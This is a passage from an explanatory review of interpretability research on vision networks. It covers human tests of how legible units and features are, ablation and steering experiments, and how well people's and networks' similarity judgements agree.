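These experiments all tested single units, many of which may be polysemantic. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared 80 units from each of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with directions that combine several units. They collected 16,835 responses from 481 people in three experiments.

To find a direction for comparison, they took the 300 images that most activated a unit and used the whole layer's activations on those images. A method called non-negative matrix factorisation then approximated the activations, A, as

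A ≈ ZDᵀ

where D holds ten directions, Z holds the strength of each direction in each image, and neither contains negative numbers. The researchers tested the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. For the unit that responds to cats and cars, this procedure might recover a direction for cats alone.

People did better with the directions than with the units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This supports the case for SAEs, although the directions came from a different method and the procedure favoured prominent directions over rare ones.

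The comparison between networks also depended on whether people were tested on units or directions. ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG-16 when people saw directions, but tests of single units did not show this difference. Colin and colleagues found that ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units, so its units were a worse guide to what it represents. The 2023 comparison of nine networks could have missed differences for the same reason.

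Human tests are expensive. The 2023 study estimated that testing every unit in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans*, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, replaced participants with a program that judges how similar images are. The program's scores closely tracked the human ones, and most of the differences between networks came from units that were very hard to understand. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also proposes a computed measure of how easy features are to understand, and treats human accuracy on the two-image task as the standard to match. Any flaw in the human task would therefore carry over to its automated replacements.

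### A shortcut in the two-image task

Three participants in the 2020 study said that the images on the left, which activate the unit least, were important to their decisions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a problem. If the images on the left all show corn and one of the two photographs in the middle also shows corn, a participant can correctly choose the other photograph without any idea of what the unit responds to.

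To measure the effect of the shortcut, the researchers replaced the nine strongly activating images with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 for the unit. These carry little or no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (51.3% to 55.9%). The shortcut therefore helps more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32.

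In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the control scores leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. Another reasonable correction is to divide each model's gain over its control score by the largest gain possible, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. This gives 57.5% and 56.9%, which is practically a tie. The control is therefore strong evidence that the original scores can't be compared directly, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32's features are easier to understand.

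The shortcut doesn't explain all of people's success either. In one version of the 2020 experiment, participants saw a single strongly activating photograph and no images on the left, so they couldn't use this kind of elimination, but they still scored 73%.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that don't offer a choice between images, and applied them to six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning that they learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are about the same size as ViT-B. They are foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied collections of data so that other programs can build on them.

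The researchers trained an SAE with 7,680 features (3,840 for the smaller ViT-S) on the last layer of each network. They chose 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category, and picked the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per network. The same feature could matter for several photographs, so the trials covered between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per network. Using the same photographs for every network made the features more comparable than a random sample of features would have been.

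In both tasks, participants saw a synthesised image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph marking the parts that contribute most to the activation. RISE, the program that made the heatmaps, estimates these contributions by hiding random parts of the photograph and recording the effect on the activation.

In the clicking task, people saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on the heatmap for that photograph, which they couldn't see. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap values are no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score, s, is then

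s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m
s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If the feature is concentrated in one place, so that 80% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 90% of the pixels scores 0.75. If the feature is spread out and only half the pixels are below average, a click that ranks equally high scores 0.9.

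Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but in this example random clicks average 0.5 only for the spread-out feature. They average 0.35 for the concentrated one, so the formula doesn't give networks with concentrated features higher scores for random clicks.

In the second task, people described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to score the plausibility of each description, meaning how well it matched small crops around the heatmap peaks in the nine photographs. They used a language encoder to score consistency, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. This task covered about 300 features per network.

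### Supervised networks and foundation models

About 440 people took part, and the analysis kept the 377 who passed checks on practice trials, attention and time taken. They gave about 13,400 responses. The table shows the median result for each network, with clicking scores multiplied by 100. The last two columns come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter report on the clicking task by Colin, Oliver and Serre. Coarse agreement is the percentage of cases in which a network and people pick the same odd one out from three pictures of different kinds of things.

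| Network | Clicking | Plausibility | Consistency | Confidence (1–5) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Coarse agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
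| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80 | 40.8 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models of its size on clicking, plausibility and consistency. In the clicking task, its lead ranged from about 6 points over CLIP and DINOv3 to 15 over DINOv2. The plausibility scores differ by much less, but their usable range is also small because mismatched descriptions and images score about 0.19 on average.

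Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. A simpler possible explanation is that the supervised networks learned from labels people had chosen, and the tests used the last layer before those labels. Features there may be easy to recognise because they are close to named categories. If so, earlier layers might show a smaller gap, or none.

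The result also depends on heatmaps, which only estimate where a feature is. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind ViT-B. There is therefore fairly good evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are less legible, but weaker evidence that all foundation models are, especially since only one supervised network of the same size was available for comparison.

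SAE instability seems to matter less. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each network and found close matches for 50% to 84% of the original features. Counting only the matched features changed the clicking scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead of the other four.

The clicking task had no reported version without examples, so it's unclear how well people could score by clicking on the most prominent object. The instructions warned participants that the feature might not concern the main object. But in the earlier task with covered squares, a rule based on the main object did almost as well as people who had seen examples.

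### Confidence without accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they ranked last on clicking and consistency and second to last on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and consistency (0.30). Average confidence ratings were all between 3.38 and 3.68, so they barely reflected differences in how well people understood the networks' features. People also confidently gave some individual features descriptions that didn't fit.

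The 2023 study found that, for almost all the networks, people's more confident answers were more often correct when the examples were photographs. With synthesised images, this held for at most two networks. A researcher who feels sure about a feature after looking at synthesised images therefore has little reason to trust that feeling without testing it.

### What goes with legibility

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between legibility and performance at classifying images, marking out regions or grouping parts of the same object. They conclude that legibility is independent of capability, but with only six networks, a correlation must be very strong to be significant. The correlations for classification and marking out regions were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. These results are as consistent with a moderate trade-off between performance and legibility as with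 no relationship.

Two properties did go with legibility. The first is locality, the concentration of a feature's activation in a small part of the image. The researchers measured it on each heatmap with the formula

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 1 if all the activation is in one pixel, about 0.59 if two pixels share it equally, and 0 if all four do. Average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score and 0.99 with plausibility. A local feature gives people something definite to point at, so a link is easy to believe.

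But the 2023 study looked for a similar link among individual units and found no reliable one. Both results can be right, because a pattern in the averages of six networks need not hold for the features inside any one of them. The studies also used different tasks, and the 2023 study tested units while the other tested SAE features. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task. That fits the locality explanation, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

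The second property, coarse agreement with people, had a reported correlation of 0.84 with the clicking score. Colin and colleagues describe this as a rank correlation, but when calculated from the figures in the table, the ordinary correlation is 0.84 and the rank correlation is 0.77, which is too low to be significant with six networks. A second set of human judgements gave 0.71, also not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as which of two similar pictures is closer to a third, had no significant correlation with the score.

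The paper tests more than 30 correlations on the same six networks, so a few could look strong by chance. Locality and coarse agreement may also rise and fall together, in which case six networks are too few to tell which of the two properties matters. All but one of the networks are about the same size, and larger ones might behave differently.

### Legible features that don't match human concepts

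Even a perfect score on these tasks wouldn't show that a feature matches a human concept. The tasks measure whether people can learn the feature's rule from examples and apply it, not whether they already sort images that way. People could probably learn the rule even for InceptionV1's units that respond to the contrast between detail and blur.

The images are also too ordinary to test whether features match human concepts. They are all ImageNet photographs, so people could click on the right place every time for a hand feature that doesn't respond to sketches or X-rays of hands. A click on a hand wouldn't show whether the feature is sensitive to the number of fingers, either.

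The comparisons between networks also show that one network can agree more with people than another without being more legible. CLIP and ViT-B have almost the same coarse agreement with people, at 50.7% and 50.6%, but ViT-B scores 6.3 points higher on clicking. DINOv3 has the highest agreement on fine distinctions, at 87.8%, while ViT-B, the most legible of the six, is second to last at 83.9%.

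## Switching features off and on

Knowing that a unit responds to trees doesn't show what the network does with the unit's output. In a scene classifier, later layers could give a tree unit almost no weight and recognise forests by their green texture instead. To find out, researchers change the unit's activation and compare the network's outputs before and after.

An image generator computes its activations before the picture exists, so a unit whose activity matches the presence of trees can't be detecting them. It may help produce the trees, or it may just be active whenever other units produce them.

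### The operations

Ablation sets a unit to zero, either across its whole activation map or at chosen positions. Insertion forces the unit to a high value, even if nothing in the image would have activated it.

When a feature lies along a direction across many units, researchers can remove or add that direction. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, removing v gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

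The product h · v measures how far the activations extend along v. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component left along v. Ablating one unit is the special case in which v points along that unit's axis. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + s·v

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. The later layers then process h′ as usual, without any retraining.

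### Trees and doors in an image generator

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used ablation and insertion on generative adversarial networks, each of which generates images of one type of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. Many units matched objects. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables varied greatly in colour, material and viewpoint.

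To test whether such units cause the objects to appear, the researchers had another network label the pixels of each generated image. They defined the average causal effect of a set of units as

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

where s measures how much of the object appears, x_on is the image with the units forced on, x_off is the image with them set to zero, and E is the average over images and positions. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from a layer of 512, so nobody can try them all. The program instead gives every unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1, adjusts the strengths to increase δ, with a penalty on large ones, and keeps the 20 strongest units.

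In conference rooms, switching off 20 units linked to people removed most of the people, and the same was true of curtains and windows when their units were switched off. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when they help to define the scene, since nearly every conference room has chairs and nearly every bedroom has a window. The generator might also spread these objects over more than 20 units. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or their parts.

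In a later study of a network that generates images of churches, Bau and colleagues picked 20 units by their IoU for trees instead of by their causal effect. Switching these units off removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images. IoU was therefore a good guide to what the units do, although nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The researchers think the generator had computed these details all along. But the later layers could also have filled the gap, because they all run again on the altered activations.

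*GAN Dissection* forced 20 door units on at one position in a church scene, setting each to its average value in places where the generator draws doors. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited the wall. It worked especially well on windows and brickwork. The same change produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

Bau and colleagues traced the signal through the later layers and found that it grew more near buildings than near trees or sky. They couldn't explain how the generator suppresses the door. The effect of the door units depends on a relation between doors and buildings, which is some evidence of structure. But the generator would almost never produce strong door activations in a patch of sky by itself, so the missing door may reflect how later layers handle unfamiliar input.

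Switching units off can also repair pictures. A person spent about ten minutes looking at the images that most activated each unit and found 20 units that were active on visible flaws. The researchers switched these units off in images that had strongly activated them, and people preferred the repaired version 72.4% of the time. When the researchers switched off 20 random units instead, the figure was 49.9%. Later researchers have looked for directions that repair generated hands in a similar way.

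### Whether selective units matter more

In classifiers, the argument has been about units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

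They then ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in loss, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. In an ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods that study units one at a time, such as feature visualisation, could be misleading.

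Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they removed a unit for beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

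For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that one unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because each class had only 200 test images and the worst result among 365 classes will usually look bad. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, which hurt the worst-hit class less than removing units did. They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found it a fairly good guide to the damage to single classes.

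Bau and colleagues obtained a similar result with VGG-16. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). The table shows the effect of removing more of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
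|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only those 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The other 364 classes followed the same pattern on average. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on different ones, so the result isn't an accident of how they chose the 20 units.

Ablation can miss important properties. Suppose two units both detect snow and the next layer uses whichever activation is higher. Removing either unit changes nothing, although the network depends on detecting snow. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out this problem and add that ablation only tests a network whose other units developed alongside the missing one, so it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place.

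They therefore changed the training, adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In a network trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network they tested worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units appear early in training and that suppressing them at that stage impairs learning.

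These results are about selectivity for classes, which is different from matching a concept. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit that responds equally to all six and to nothing else would be an excellent animal detector, but its class selectivity would be only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't measure selectivity for features, and Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched concepts tended to be important to many classes. A network may therefore do well with few class-selective units and still rely heavily on units that detect snow or beds.

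### Sensitivity to a chosen concept

Ablation tests what a given unit does, whereas testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records one layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

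The next step measures how fast the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In the formula S = ∇h(f(x)) · v, x is a photograph of a zebra, f(x) is the layer's activations, v is the direction for "striped" in that layer, and h is the rest of the network up to the logit for "zebra". The gradient ∇h lists how fast that logit rises with each activation. If the layer has two units, with rates of 0.5 and −0.2, and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

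Even a random set of pictures gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" at first scored high for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed. Using only 30 pictures for each concept, the method also supported the suspicion from *Inceptionism* that the network treats arms as evidence for dumbbells.

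A test is more convincing when its answer is partly known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words written on them, and varied how often the word was correct. They then removed the words to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. People shown saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's answer, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

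TCAV measures the effect of an extremely small step without changing the activations, though, and a larger step might have a different effect. The score also counts only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1. And the vector may include whatever else the example pictures share. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example pictures of CEOs included suits. A high score shows that the network is sensitive to a direction that separates examples the researcher chose, but that direction may not be a distinct feature in the network.

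### Steering with SAE features

Researchers can also steer with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, cite work from 2025 and 2026 that uses SAE features to control diffusion models, improve CLIP-style classification without labelled examples, and reduce mentions of objects that aren't in a picture. Their own aim is to find out what a feature means. For example, one feature may represent the presence of a pattern and another its density, but if both are active on the same patches of the same birds, researchers can't tell them apart from their top-activating images.

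Gu and colleagues change a feature and turn the result back into a picture. For each patch where the feature is strongly active, they compute

h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z·w

where h is the patch's vector, z is the feature's activation, w is its direction and γ is the new strength. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. They add this change to the original vector instead of using the SAE's reconstruction, which would bring in errors from every other feature. The encoder's last layer processes the edited patches, and a separate decoder network draws the picture. In one case, the top images suggested something about pale tail feathers but also about the bird's pose or being in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which favours the first reading.

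To test whether such pictures help, the researchers showed a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images activated it more. They tested 1,000 features with five pairs each, choosing pairs that looked alike to the encoder but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3% with top-activating images alone, 73.0% when images with low activations were added, and 74.8% when the edited pictures were added too.

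Across eight combinations of encoder and dataset, that last step raised the score by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven cases and lowered it by 0.7 in the eighth. The gain is small but fairly consistent. Ordinary images with low activations helped considerably more. The judge was a language model, so people might benefit more or less.

The edits also often failed to change features as intended. When Gu and colleagues passed the edited pictures back through the encoder, the chosen patch feature had moved in the right direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, which summarises the whole image. The researchers edited those features indirectly, by combining the patch features that influence them most. A visible change may also come partly from the decoder, which has learned what birds usually look like.

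### How often meaning and effect agree

Kulkarni and colleagues provide the most direct count. They scored all 65,536 features of their CLIP SAE in two ways. The first score measures how well the name from CLIP-Dissect fits the feature. For the second, they set the feature to a fixed value at every position, gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, and asked it to say in one word what the image showed. This score measures how close the answer is in meaning to the feature's name.

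| | Answer matches the name well | Answer matches poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Name fits the feature well | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Name fits poorly | 25.03% | 36.26% |

Of the features whose names fit well, 49% also had the effect that the name suggests, compared with 41% of the other features. Overall, 18.84% of features did well on both scores, not much more than the 17.0% expected if the scores were unrelated. So a feature's apparent meaning was a very weak predictor of its effect in this test.

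The cut-off between "well" and "poorly" is the average score, so the percentages depend on how the features compare with one another, not on a fixed standard. The test may also be too hard, because many of the available names are colours and textures, while people asked what a picture shows usually name an object. Every feature was also forced to the same value, although some features may normally have a far wider range than others.

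Zhou and colleagues' ablations gave a more encouraging result for single units. They trained a simple program to predict, from how well a unit matched each visual concept, which of 365 classes would suffer most if the unit were removed. On networks it hadn't seen, the program was right 38.67% of the time, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. The program could learn from other networks which concepts matter for which scenes, so the result shows that a unit's meaning carries information about its effect, not that 39% of units do what their names suggest.

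### Activations the network rarely produces

Every intervention, even setting a unit to zero, gives the later layers input they may never have received in training. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero. A likely reason is that many units are usually at zero. If a unit is at 0 for 95% of images and at 10 for the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes.

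Strong steering can make a feature's effect harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues compared their combined patch features with moving the patches straight along the gradient of the class-token feature. With the gradient, the picture collapsed once the change exceeded about 1% of the patch vectors' overall size, and the target feature stopped rising. Their own method kept working up to about 20%. A researcher who saw only the collapsed picture might wrongly conclude that the feature controls brightness or contrast.

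Small changes avoid much of this problem, but other units can more easily mask their effects. Researchers can guard against both errors by testing a range of strengths, removing units in groups, and comparing the results with those of equally large changes in random directions.

### Large effects and single meanings

If removing a unit has a large effect, the network uses that unit, but the unit may still have more than one meaning. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Removing it could harm the recognition of both, and someone who tested only cats would conclude that it was a cat unit. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that seemed to respond to trade signs on a white background. This harmed the recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles most. Lettering could explain all three results, but so could bold colours on a pale surface, and the ablation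 doesn't show which explanation is right.

A unit can also be interpretable and important to the network, yet respond to a picture in a way that doesn't match what people see in it. Bau and colleagues added a perturbation too faint to see to a photograph of a ski resort, which made VGG-16 classify it as a bedroom. The snow unit, which the network relies on to recognise ski resorts, became less active, as did the units for mountains, houses and trees. Units for beds, heads and sofas became active where the photograph showed none of these. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the wrong one.

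## People and networks judging the same images

The attacked photograph of a ski resort is only one image that people and a network classify differently. To find out how far such disagreements extend, researchers give people and networks the same images and compare the answers. Some use ordinary photographs and ask which ones are most alike. Others make images that should get different answers from people and networks if they recognise things in different ways.

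### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision networks choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the networks' choice to surface properties such as background colour and texture.

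The largest set of human choices uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects, and contains 4.7 million choices made by 12,340 people. The objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200, and usually only one person judged each of those.

A network trained to label images doesn't pick odd ones out, so researchers work out a choice from its activations. They take one layer's vector for each image and compute the similarity of each pair as a dot product:

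Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ

The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. Suppose the layer has two units, one for mammals and one for sandy backgrounds. The fox's activations are (1, 2), the starfish's are (0, 2) and the cat's are (1, 0). The similarity is 4 for the fox and the starfish, 1 for the fox and the cat, and 0 for the starfish and the cat, so the network's odd one out is the cat. Researchers can also turn the three similarities into probabilities:

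P(cat) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.94

A network's agreement with people depends on which layer the vectors come from. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that agreement peaked in the last layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images with text.

People don't always agree with each other. In one check, 30 people judged the same 1,000 THINGS triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, calculate that each person's choice matched the others' most common choice 67.8% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. A network that predicts individual choices can't be expected to do much better than 67.8%.

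### The dimensions behind the choices

The share of matching choices shows how often people and a network agree, but not what their choices are based on. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to find that out for VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. They derived 20 million choices from its second-to-last layer, using 13 photographs of each THINGS object. A program then gave every image a score on each of 150 dimensions and adjusted the scores until they predicted the choices. The scores couldn't be negative, and the program pushed most of them to zero and dropped dimensions that applied to hardly any objects. This left 70 dimensions for VGG-16, and the same procedure left 68 for the human choices.

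Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as "round", "green" or "food-related". Raters who didn't know where each dimension came from judged the human ones to be mainly semantic, meaning they concern what a thing is or what people know about it. More of the network's dimensions were visual, or a mixture of both. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP.

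Across all pairs of objects, human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The closest pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but even these could differ considerably in which objects scored high or low. The animal dimension derived from human judgements was high for animals in general. Its counterpart in VGG-16 was very low for some animals, and high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. Mahner and colleagues had already examined the network's dimensions with heatmaps, synthesised images and edited photographs, and all three methods seemed to confirm the dimensions' names. The mismatch appeared only when they compared the dimensions directly with the human ones, which is good evidence that a feature can be easy to interpret without matching the concept it is named after.

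They also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. For instance, given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both reliably pick the cake as the odd one out, but a person could choose it because the other two are animals, and a network because the other two are a dull colour.

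Part of the difference may come from the task. People recognise the objects before comparing them, so they can draw on anything they know about tapirs and sheep. Mahner and colleagues accept that human vision might rely mainly on visual properties to recognise an object, and that semantic properties might become important only afterwards. If so, VGG-16 would be a worse model of human similarity judgements than of human recognition.

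Most people can't name many kinds of rock, so knowledge of categories plays a smaller role when they judge photographs of rocks. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that take both images and text to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. They turned the ratings into a map with eight dimensions and rotated it to fit people's descriptions of the rocks. GPT-4o's map had a correlation with those descriptions of 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. The map derived from ResNet-50, a classifier trained without text, contained almost no information about hue (0.01). When GPT-4o's map was given ten dimensions, its correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings had apparently already reflected hue.

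The comparisons using rock images suggest that some networks represent the visual properties people use, and differ from people mostly in how much weight they give each property. However, the method rotates and stretches the network's map of the images to fit the human one, which makes a good match easier to get.

### Coarse and fine distinctions

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement between people and networks depends on how different the three pictures in each triplet are. They collected a new set of human choices, called Levels, with three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show things from broadly different categories, fine triplets show things from the same category, and class-boundary triplets test whether the network separates one class from another. The table gives the range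 of scores across networks, before and after the researchers retrained them to imitate human judgements.

| Triplets | Original networks (%) | Retrained networks (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The original networks did well at class boundaries, which most of them had been trained on directly or indirectly. On coarse triplets, however, the supervised classifier ViT-B scored only 36.1%, barely better than guessing. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that it placed lizards close to plants because their textures, colours and backgrounds are similar. Its training did not penalise this as long as it could tell the two apart.

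Some networks score higher than the level of agreement among people. This can happen because the networks' choices are compared with the majority choice for each triplet, and individual people often disagree with the majority. A network that always chose the majority's answer would score 100%. A score above the human figure means that a network matches the majority choice more often than most people do.

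The ranking of the original networks is less certain than the general pattern. Muttenthaler and colleagues report coarse agreement of 36.1% for ViT-B and 57.4% for DINOv2. Colin and colleagues, who used a similar measure in their study of legibility, found the opposite order, with 50.6% for ViT-B and 41.9% for DINOv2. The two groups may have used different versions of the networks or different layers, but the reversal weakens any conclusion that depends on the exact order, including the link between coarse agreement and legibility.

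Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models that also accept images, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks. Both did much worse than the retrained networks, so training on a great deal of text hadn't closed the gap in these two models.

### Retraining on human judgements

The obvious way to improve agreement is to train a network on the human choices, but with only 1,854 photographs a large network soon overfits and loses much of what it had learned before. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore kept the weights of a SigLIP network fixed and trained only a small addition on top, which mixes and rescales the activations:

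x′ = Wx + b

A penalty kept W close to a matrix that scales every activation equally. In the fox example, W could double the mammal unit and halve the background unit. The fox then becomes (2, 1), the starfish (0, 1) and the cat (2, 0). The similarity between the fox and the cat is now 4, and the similarity between the fox and the starfish is 1, so the starfish is the odd one out.

The researchers trained the addition on estimated probabilities for the three possible answers, so it also captured how unsure people were. The adapted network predicted 61.7% of human choices on new THINGS triplets, and the researchers put the highest achievable score at 66.7%. They then used this network as a teacher to retrain several other networks, this time changing the networks' own weights. They grouped the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's vectors and drew ten million triplets,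 each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The other networks were trained on the teacher's probabilities for these triplets.

The retrained ViT-B put lizards near other animals. The retrained networks' uncertainty between the three answers also correlated with how long people took to choose. On coarse triplets, the correlation was about 0.5, compared with less than 0.2 for the original networks. Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks. When the networks learned each new class from a single labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

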